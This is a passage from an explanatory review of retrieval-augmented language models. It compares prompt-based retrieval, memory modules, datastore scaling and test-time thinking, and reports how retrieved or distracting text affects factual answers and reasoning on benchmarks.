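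*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models available only through a company's website. It adds each passage to a separate copy of the prompt, runs the frozen model on every copy, and averages the next-token probabilities as RAG-Token does. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised the MMLU score of Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, from 68.3% to 71.4%. The gain was 2.8 points in the social sciences and 1.0 in science and mathematics, which suggests that the passages mostly supplied facts.

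### Why the prompt won, and what it gave up

Prompting avoids the cost of retraining. Shi and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Fine-tuning it takes 72 graphics processors at about $15,000 each, or more than $1 million of hardware. Ram and colleagues attribute RETRO's limited adoption to its changes to the architecture and the retraining they require. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) describes a general shift from specially designed models to adding retrieved text to the prompts of existing ones.

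Prompts also became longer. Ram and colleagues limited their models to 1,024 tokens, so they used one passage at a time, and REPLUG used averaging partly to get around the same limit. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they can fit many times Fusion-in-Decoder's 100 passages without a special encoder.

| System | Where retrieved text acts | Does the model train with retrieval? | Does the retriever learn from the model's success? |
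|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Output probabilities | No | No |
| RETRO | Inner layers | Yes | No |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Decoder | Yes | No |
| Atlas | Decoder | Yes | Yes |
| In-context retrieval | Prompt | No | No, in the basic version |
| REPLUG | Prompt, one passage per copy | No | Optionally |

Most prompt-based systems gave up training the retriever (the last column). In a 3-billion-parameter version of *Atlas*, freezing the retriever during fine-tuning on 64 examples lowered the Natural Questions score from 44.3% to 36.8%. Fact-checking and dialogue scores changed by about a point or less, so a general-purpose retriever can be good enough for some tasks.

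A frozen language model can be used to train a retriever if its output probabilities are available. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned REPLUG's retriever to favor passages that made the correct continuation of a text more probable according to a smaller version of GPT-3. This improved next-word prediction for all eight models they tested, but raised Codex's MMLU score only from 71.4% to 71.8%. *RA-DIT* (2023) fine-tunes both the retriever and the language model, with retrieved text placed in the prompt.

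*CLaRa* (2025) trains the retriever and the generator on one next-token loss, with no labels for relevant documents. It compresses documents into short sets of vectors and then freezes them, much as the 2020 RAG model froze its passage vectors, so training changes only the query side and the generator. Choosing the top few documents normally blocks the training signal, because each document is either chosen or not, so CLaRa uses a smooth approximation of the choice that lets the signal through. If the question is which city hosted the first modern Olympic Games, this training favors documents that mention "Athens 1896", while a standard retriever may overlook the words "first" or "modern".

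Unmodified models also have not been trained to use retrieved passages. *Atlas* averaged 30.0% on three tasks after 64 examples when it was pre-trained without retrieval, and 42.2% when it was pre-trained with a fixed retriever. Wang and colleagues likewise found that giving the passages RETRO retrieved directly to an ordinary model could lower its scores. Those models were small and had little or no training in following instructions, so the disadvantage is probably smaller today.

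### Moving knowledge out of the weights again

Training a model with an external memory might also leave more of its weights available for reasoning, since they wouldn't have to store facts. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on this, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* treats the division of training text between weights and datastore as a design choice.

The Co-LMLM system of Feldman and colleagues stores facts as readable text outside the model's weights. For each lookup, the query is the model's own internal vector at the marker. A version with 360 million weights had lower perplexity than a standard model of the same size trained on 40 times as much text. It did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a benchmark of short fact questions, but only matched standard models on general tests of language understanding.

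Other designs store the memory in a separate neural network. *MLP Memory* (2025) pre-trains such a network to imitate a retriever over the whole training set, so no search is needed when the model is in use. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) tested a separately pre-trained memory on 13 tasks with three sizes of model. Without examples in the prompt, the memory raised the average score by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The gain was larger on TriviaQA (4.6 points), where a single fact is enough, than on HotpotQA (1.7 points).

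The best evidence that memory can help reasoning comes from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University. It introduces Engram, a memory that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens in a large table. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two and the last three tokens into positions in the table, and the model fetches the vectors stored there. The model scales the result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context, and adds it to its own internal vector. This happens at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

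Their baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many sub-networks and activates only a few for each token. For the version with memory, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable sub-networks and spent the weights on a table of 5.7 billion numbers. Both models have 26.7 billion weights, use the same computation per token, and trained on the same text. A larger version has a table of 18.5 billion numbers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

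| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | With memory | With larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and some reasoning | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
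| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

On most reasoning tests, the memory helped at least as much as it did on the fact questions. Cheng and colleagues explain this by how models process names. An ordinary model needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. A lookup can supply this almost at once, leaving more layers for the rest of the problem. In support, they found that the internal vectors at layer 5 of the model with memory most resemble those at about layer 12 of the baseline. Switching the memory off after training cut performance on fact benchmarks to 29–44% of its former level, while reading comprehension kept 81–93%. They draw no firm conclusions from this test about mathematics or code, because a model trained with the memory may fail on complex tasks without it for other reasons.

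This is decent evidence that a model can reason better when it uses fewer of its layers to recognize familiar phrases. It is weaker evidence for retrieval in the usual sense, because the table stores learned vectors rather than text that people can read, check or update. Some of the differences are also small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 3.0 points means five more problems solved, and most of that gain disappeared when the table was made three times larger.

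## How much does retrieval improve factual answers, and for which questions?

Retrieval helps most with questions about obscure subjects, and Natural Questions contains few of these. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a test that has many more. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 14,000 questions using templates such as "In what city was ... born?" They estimated how well known each subject is from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

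Ten models answered the questions without retrieval. The best, a version of GPT-3, got about 35% right. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, it got 19% right, while models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights got 15% and 16%. Larger models therefore knew much more about famous subjects but very little more about obscure ones.

Mallen and colleagues then put one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in front of each question. On the 4,000 obscure questions, a model with 2.7 billion weights and a paragraph did better than GPT-3 without one. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the paragraph. These are the results for GPT-3 on the whole test:

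| Without the paragraph | With the paragraph | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 7 points. Most of the new errors occurred when the search returned a paragraph without the answer. The paragraph contained the answer for only 42% of questions, so there was a lot of room to improve the search.

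Mallen and colleagues tried searching only for obscure subjects, those whose page views fell below a threshold set for each type of question. The best version, which combined retrieved paragraphs with ones that GPT-3 wrote itself, answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system that used the same method for every question. The smaller models gained little because their own knowledge was rarely more reliable than search.

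Newer models store far more of the rare facts, but they often fail to produce them when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it after reading the preceding text from Wikipedia, about 100 words that do not include the answer. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two asking for the band and two for the club.

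GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them without thinking first. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between rare and popular facts came almost entirely from recall. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, but it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Small models lack many of the facts. Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion.

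Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so these models have probably stored a smaller share of what is in sources such as local newspapers or company files. The test for storage resembles retrieval, in that a hundred words on the right topic were often enough to bring out a fact that a bare question did not. This may partly explain why the 2020 RAG model could answer some questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

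### What a larger datastore adds

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested how the gain from retrieval grows with the amount of text searched. Their datastore, MassiveDS, has 1.4 trillion tokens, about 83% from general web text and the rest from books, scientific papers, encyclopedias, forums, code, mathematics and medicine.

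Building a separate index for every datastore size would have taken too much computing, so they searched the full collection once and saved a long list of passages for each question. To simulate a datastore a tenth of the size, they kept each passage on the list with a probability of one in ten and gave the model the three highest-ranked passages that remained. With a long enough list, this almost always gives the same three passages as searching the smaller collection.

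Scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA rose steadily as the datastore grew. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 beat the 13-billion-weight version and the newer 8-billion-weight Llama 3, neither of which used retrieval. The table compares the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 without retrieval, searching Wikipedia alone, and searching all of MassiveDS. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

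| Benchmark | Closed-book | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Adding more than a trillion tokens from beyond Wikipedia did not improve results on Natural Questions, because the benchmark's answers come from Wikipedia. Results on this benchmark still rose steadily with datastore size, probably because a random tenth of MassiveDS contains only about a tenth of Wikipedia. The wider collection did help on TriviaQA.

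The gains on MMLU and MedQA were smaller. Larger datastores raised MMLU scores for all the Llama models, but on MedQA they helped mainly the weakest one. Retrieval did not let a smaller model overtake a larger one on either test. Shao and colleagues also compared two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and OLMo had been trained on more and better text. The two families gained about equally from retrieval on the two fact benchmarks. On MMLU and MedQA, OLMo gained consistently, while Pythia scored near chance even at 12 billion weights, with or without retrieved passages.

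Shao and colleagues conclude that models learn early in training to copy a fact from a passage, but that using a passage to answer a harder question requires a more capable model. This seems right for Pythia, but it doesn't explain why capable models also gained less on these tests. Shao and colleagues suspect that MassiveDS lacked the right sources, such as textbooks. Lyu and colleagues later tested this explanation with a more selective datastore called CompactDS.

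Better search would also help on fact questions. When Shao and colleagues re-sorted the top 500 passages by whether they contained the answer, Llama 2 scored much higher than it did with a trained reranker. This sorting requires knowing the answers, so the result is a rough upper limit on what better search could achieve.

### How much text to train on, and how much to search

Shao and colleagues mostly used models that were already trained, so they couldn't freely vary how much training each one had before retrieval. For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues trained their own models in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They also built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source, with separate versions for text the model had and had not trained on.

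They tested each combination on nine benchmarks, with five retrieved passages per question. Their main measure is the perplexity of the right answer, where lower is again better. Without retrieval, perplexity follows a formula of a kind that researchers have used for years to plan training runs:

$$P=\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{d^{\beta}}+L_0$$

*n* is the number of weights and *d* the number of training tokens, both in billions. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, the second shrinks as it trains on more text, and *L*₀ is the floor that neither can lower. Singh and colleagues fitted the other letters to their measurements, separately for each benchmark. With a datastore of *r* billion tokens, they subtract a term for what retrieval contributes:

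$$L=P-\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta\,r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

Because of the logarithm, the gain grows more slowly as the datastore gets larger, and η sets how early the growth begins. *C* sets the overall size of the gain. The two factors in the denominator let the gain depend on the model, where *s* is the model's training tokens per weight, divided by ten. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per weight gain more. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. At equal training per weight, a model a tenth of the size therefore gains about four times as much (10^0.604) from the same datastore. A model of the same size with ten times the training per weight gains 55% as much (10^−0.258).

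The formula's average error on results that Singh and colleagues had held back was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a version in which every model gains equally and 9.2% for one without retrieval. The error was 33% when they used the larger models to predict the smallest.

In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, a datastore with one token per model weight gave the models a median of 91% of the largest gain measured, and datastores twenty times that size added little. Shao and colleagues found a steady rise, but they counted right answers, while Singh and colleagues measured how probable the right answer was. Retrieval raised that probability, but seldom enough for the model to give the right answer, so the share of exactly right answers hardly changed on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult fact questions.

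I also doubt that the early gain comes mainly from finding answers. For the smallest model, one token per weight means 30 million tokens, about as much text as a few hundred novels. A random sample of web pages that size can't contain the answers to many Google queries. Singh and colleagues read the retrieved passages and found that these often matched the topic without stating the answer. Some did state it. Without retrieval, a model dated the last visit to the moon to "200 years ago", and with passages on the Apollo missions it answered 1972. But much of the improvement in perplexity may come from text on the right topic, which makes the right kind of word more likely. A control with randomly chosen passages, like the one Arabzadeh and colleagues used, would help show how much.

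### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

Small models gained most from retrieval on seven of the nine benchmarks, as measured by perplexity. But larger models and models with more training per weight gained more in accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks where Singh and colleagues could fit the formula to error rates.

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than that of every other answer. As an invented example, suppose a question has two options and each model chooses the more probable one.

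| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Right answer's share | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, closed-book | 0.002 | 0.006 | 25% | Wrong |
| Small, with passages | 0.020 | 0.050 | 29% | Wrong |
| Large, closed-book | 0.20 | 0.25 | 44% | Wrong |
| Large, with passages | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | Right |

The retrieved passages make the right answer ten times as probable for the small model because they introduce the topic's vocabulary. They raise the probability of the wrong answer nearly as much, since it comes from the same topic, so the model's choice stays the same. The large model already gives both answers a fair probability without the passages, which leaves less room for an increase, but the passages help it distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

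Singh and colleagues found where the reversal arises using a third measure, the Brier loss, which lies between the other two. It takes each option's share of the total probability and adds up the squared differences from the ideal, which is 100% for the right option and 0% for the rest. In the example, the loss falls from 1.13 to 1.02 for the small model and from 0.62 to 0.32 for the large one, so the large model gains more, as it does in accuracy. In the real data, the Brier loss agreed with accuracy about which models gain more on five of the six benchmarks, and perplexity agreed with it on only one. The disagreement therefore starts when the options' probabilities are compared with each other, before the model picks one.

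Accuracy is the better guide for someone who wants right answers, and it suggests that retrieval remains useful as models improve. But these are multiple-choice tests on models of at most 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the systems people use today.

### Retrieving what the model has already read

The second version of the datastore contained only text from the model's own training. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, it gave 72–92% of the improvement in perplexity that new text gave. New information added most when the model had trained little, and almost nothing when it had trained a lot. In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues had also improved a model's predictions by having it search the text it had trained on.

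This makes retrieval a partial substitute for further training, and Singh and colleagues calculated how many training tokens one datastore token is worth. On Natural Questions, the figure was 0.23 for a model that had trained on one token per weight, 2.7 at ten tokens per weight, and 13.6 at a hundred. It rises mainly because further training helps less and less.

Whether putting text in a datastore takes less computation than training on it depends on the retriever. Shao and colleagues used a retriever with 177 million weights, so preparing the datastore took much less computation than training on the same text. Singh and colleagues used one with 8 billion weights, larger than any model they tested. They estimate that turning the datastore into vectors took about half as much computation as training their 1-billion-weight model and almost twelve times as much as training their 30-million-weight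 model.

### Thinking longer instead of searching

Retrieval may often supply facts that a model already stores in its weights, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering can also recover such facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 11–12% of the facts when they thought first, compared with 26–34% without thinking. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. It helped more with rare facts, adding 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

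This is odd, because recalling where Oasis first played shouldn't take step-by-step reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause with models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that both conditions use the same weights. They sampled 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions, half of which came from a corrected version of SimpleQA. In one condition, they replaced the model's thinking trace with "Let me think." repeated to match its length. Gemini 2.5 Flash still improved, from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. With its own thinking traces, it got 27.9% and 56.9%.

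For a single attempt, most of the gain came from filler text with no content. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more computation. Gekhman and colleagues ruled out that the model simply works better with its reasoning mode on, because writing the filler sentence only once helped less. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, SimpleQA scores fell.

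With repeated attempts, filler no longer matched real thinking, and the content of the trace started to matter. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts worked better than filler of the same length. For example, the model answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. It correctly named Birendra when given its own list of related facts about earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler.

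In effect, the model was retrieving facts from its own weights, and false ones could mislead it, as with any unreliable source. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check every fact in the traces with a web search. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of traces without false facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared traces for the same question. The difference was smaller but still there.

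Models can also learn to do this better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) mainly tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. A second model extracted an answer from each output, and that answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. Closed-book, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score with reasoning slightly, to 61.2%. The same words did not help on MATH, probably because the model had already trained extensively on mathematical reasoning.

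They then trained the model on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for right answers. Its TriviaQA score rose to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. The TriviaQA gain is much larger by exact match, from 36.5% to 63.6%, partly because the model learned to give answers in the expected short form. The traces became only slightly longer and no more logical to a human reader. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner.

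On SimpleQA, the same training raised the score only from 3.5% to 4.1%. A model of this size has probably never stored most of those facts, so thinking can't recover them. Thinking can therefore replace some retrieval in large models, but much less in small ones. These closed-book experiments don't measure how much retrieval adds for a large model that already thinks before it answers.

### Leading models, with and without search

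Models now score high on the older benchmarks without retrieval. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got 91.5% on TriviaQA and 58.1% on Natural Questions when Ma and Hewitt tested it this way. Retrieval could therefore add at most 8.5 points on TriviaQA. There are fewer errors for retrieval to fix on Natural Questions than the score suggests, because the benchmark's lists of accepted answers are incomplete and some correct answers are marked wrong.

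Developers now use harder questions for closed-book tests, such as Anthropic's internal 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 60.1% right without search, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 got 41%. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the remaining 27%, so even a very strong model gives many false answers when it relies only on its weights.

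The most detailed figures for models with search come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in 2025 that shows errors in responses to real ChatGPT requests.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
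| o3 (reasoning model) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Even with web access, one in five responses from GPT-4o and o3 contained a major error. Reasoning alone was not enough to prevent these errors, since o3 reasons at length and did no better than GPT-4o, which doesn't. GPT-5 with thinking did much better than both, but still made a major error in about one response in twenty.

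OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) shows a modest improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 with thinking. Incorrect claims fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, and responses with a major error fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. GPT-5's rates in the chart were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the two tests must differ, and only comparisons within each test mean much.

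The newest models are harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the first seven points of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern security, alignment and misuse rather than factual accuracy. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

None of these figures shows whether a wrong answer came from a search that missed the right source or from a model that had the source and still got the answer wrong. From the shares in the PopQA table, I estimate roughly that GPT-3, an older model, wrongly answered about 16% of the questions for which the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer, and about 90% of those for which it did not. Current models surely read better than GPT-3, but the harder questions they are given also have answers spread over several long pages, and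 a test with one short Wikipedia paragraph doesn't measure how well they handle that.

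## Why can retrieved text fail to help a model reason?

A question that needs several facts gives a retrieval system more ways to go wrong than a PopQA question does. The search may miss a fact that is worded very differently from the question. The generator may receive every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. It may also use irrelevant text, or repeat something from its training that the retrieved text contradicts. Researchers have tested each of these failures, and most early results gave little evidence that retrieval helps with reasoning.

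### Similar text and needed text

*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* uses the question "Phobos should be classified as which type of body?" A reader can infer that Phobos is a moon from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a kind of planet, and moons orbit planets. A retriever that ranks statements by their similarity to the question easily finds the first. It may then rank a statement about the origin of the name "Phobos" above the other two, because they don't mention Phobos.

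The researchers measured this on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that each come with up to 25 short statements, up to 12 of them necessary. They told each retriever how many statements to return and checked how many of the necessary ones it found. On the question-answering task, Contriever, the best dense retriever they tested, found 47% of the necessary statements. REALM's retriever found about 40%, and DPR about 15%.

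Choosing among 25 statements is much easier than searching millions of passages. But a large datastore often contains a passage that directly states the conclusion, such as the Wikipedia passage that calls Phobos a moon. The test is therefore most relevant to questions whose answers nobody has written down yet.

### All the statements, and still the wrong answer

To test the generators on their own, the researchers gave them only the necessary statements. They compared kNN-LM, REALM, Fusion-in-Decoder, Atlas and Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions, each with about 250 million weights. Every system did much worse with the separate statements than with a single statement of the conclusion, such as "Phobos is a kind of moon".

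Three of the systems improved as they received more of the necessary statements, but REALM, which reads one passage at a time, did not. One question was which season Andy probably experiences in August. REALM received statements that Andy lives in the southern hemisphere and that August is winter there, but answered "in southern hemisphere".

The researchers then tested whether the retriever or the generator was more to blame, using Contriever and Flan-T5 on 340 questions. Contriever missed at least one necessary statement for nearly 85% of them, and Flan-T5 answered 19% of those correctly. When Contriever found every necessary statement, Flan-T5 answered 34% correctly. The researchers blame the retriever more, but the generator was also a large part of the problem, because a perfect retriever would have raised overall accuracy only from about 21% to about 34%. Even that is probably optimistic,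 because the questions with complete retrieval are likely to be the easier ones.

Part of the failure comes from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. In a sample of 50 answers that Flan-T5 gave when it was given the conclusion directly, 32% were correct but scored low because of their wording. Model size also mattered a great deal. A Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 51.8% when it had to combine statements to reach the conclusion and 59.7% when it was given the conclusion. Having to combine statements lowered that model's score by only about 8 points, so most of its shortfall from 100% had other causes.

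*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from ByteDance, applies the same idea to newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. PhD students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and listed the concepts needed to answer each one. The researchers tested every model with the question alone, with the list of concepts, with documents that contain the concepts, and with those documents plus distractors. If a model scores lower with the documents than with the list, the difference shows how much it loses by having to find the concepts in long text, and any further drop with the distractors shows how much it loses by having to ignore them.

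Some models did worse with all the documents than with none. Others named the right concept but, instead of carrying it out as a procedure, fell back on a plausible rule of thumb. These failures occur in strong models, but the benchmark doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers kept only questions that a test model sometimes got wrong even when given the concepts. They also cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters, which may have removed some of the concepts.

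### Better word prediction without better reasoning

kNN-LM, which mixes votes from similar stored text into each prediction, is a useful test case because it clearly improves next-word prediction. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* checked whether the improvement carries over to reasoning, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One datastore mixed Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other held about 3,900 mathematics textbooks.

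Each datastore improved predictions on its own kind of text. With Llama 2, the mixed datastore lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 10.63 to 9.74, and the textbooks lowered it on mathematical text from 7.90 to 7.23. Scores also rose on many simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2's score fell from 14.8% without a datastore to 12.1% with the mixed one and 13.5% with the textbooks. It also did slightly worse on HotpotQA with either datastore. The researchers conclude that kNN-LM hurts reasoning, but most of the drops in their tables are under one point, so it is safer to conclude only that kNN-LM does not help.

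Tuning the method did not help with these tasks either. When the researchers chose the weight of the votes using a few examples from HotpotQA and another question set, the best value was close to zero, which effectively switches the datastore off.

In one of their examples, the plain model correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but kNN-LM answered Asda because its retrieved neighbors included a news story in which "Asda" followed the words "supermarket giant". Such text is good evidence that a supermarket's name comes next, but poor evidence of which one.

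Retrieval can improve a model's prediction while making its answer worse. Suppose the model alone gives Tesco a probability of 0.30 and Asda 0.25. The retrieved neighbors give Tesco 35% of their votes and Asda 60%, and the votes have a weight of 0.2.

| Answer | Model alone | Neighbors' votes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesco | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.31 |
| Asda | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.32 |

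The probability of the right answer rises, which improves perplexity, but Asda, a wrong answer, now has a higher probability. Singh and colleagues similarly found that perplexity and accuracy diverged when they put passages in the prompt.

Retrieved text can also match only part of a multi-hop question. One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and had a guest role in *Twin Peaks*. The neighbors all came from text about *Stargate SG-1*, and kNN-LM named an actor from that series who did not fit the *Twin Peaks* half of the question. In a counting problem, the retrieved neighbors favored 10 because that number had followed similar-looking text, but the musical instruments in the question added up to 11.

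The researchers also put the test questions and their answers into the datastore, so that the right word was always among the neighbors. Llama 3's score rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA. Better search would therefore help a lot, but more than half the answers were still wrong even when the datastore contained the right ones. These results may not carry over to systems that put passages in the prompt.

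### One irrelevant sentence

Irrelevant text can lower a model's score even when the needed facts are present. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

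"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tested a version of OpenAI's Codex on math problems with an irrelevant sentence added. The model, which wrote out its steps, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. When each problem was tried with several different added sentences, the model got only 6 of the 100 problems right every time. It scored 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was unrelated. Whether the number in the added sentence was similar in size to the others in the problem mattered much less.

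Simple measures recovered much of the loss. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised the score to 77.8%, and taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. The test was harsher than ordinary retrieval in one respect, because the extra sentence appeared inside the problem, where a solver expects every fact to matter. Since the researchers had picked problems that at least one of their methods could solve, any rewording would probably have lowered the scores a little.

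Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, tested the effect of irrelevant context in a more controlled way, using artificial problems. Distractors led models to follow the wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors made the models more resistant, including on kinds of problems they had not trained on.

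In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 by adding either a random document or a misleading text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives three models' scores on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and on two reasoning-intensive benchmarks.

| Model | Added text | MuSiQue | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
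|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 87.3 | 84.4 | 87.7 |
| | Random document | 85.0 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| | Misleading text | 37.4 | 69.8 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 85.0 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| | Random document | 74.0 | 75.3 | 86.7 |
| | Misleading text | 64.3 | 73.2 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 80.0 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| | Random document | 69.0 | 76.5 | 69.8 |
| | Misleading text | 67.2 | 76.3 | 41.4 |

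Misleading text lowered Gemini's score by 50 points on MuSiQue but by fewer than 5 on AIME. This makes sense because the answer to a MuSiQue question comes from the text, while an AIME problem contains everything needed to solve it. But DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern, so the type of task doesn't fully explain the difference. With only 30 AIME problems, a change of 3 points is about one problem.

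Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, but that figure is the fall in one 8-billion-parameter model's average score over eleven tests, including tests of tool use and social bias. The average is a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull almost to zero. Their misleading texts are also worse than what most searches return. Ordinary web pages can still do harm. In Arabzadeh and colleagues' tests, passages from a collection of mathematical web pages lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 from 78.3% to 63.3%.

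With distractors present, the models' accuracy fell as their thinking traces got longer, though harder questions also lead to longer traces. Lee and colleagues had some success training models with a reward for picking out the useful information in their traces as well as for the right answer. Against misleading text, a model with 4 billion weights trained this way scored only 33.4 on average, compared with 31.5 for rewarding right answers alone.

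Text that does not contain the answer can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave a Llama model the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the most probable continuations included "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the main language of Russia is Russian, the model favored "Spanish". The statement showed what kind of answer the sentence called for. This effect may also explain some of the perplexity gains Singh and colleagues measured.

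### When is the text enough?

To separate search errors from reading errors, researchers can check whether the answer's words appear in the retrieved text, but this is crude and requires knowing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that can be applied without needing to know the answer. A text is sufficient if a reader could give a plausible, definite answer from it, even if that answer is false. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, a text saying only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. If it adds that her name is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient.

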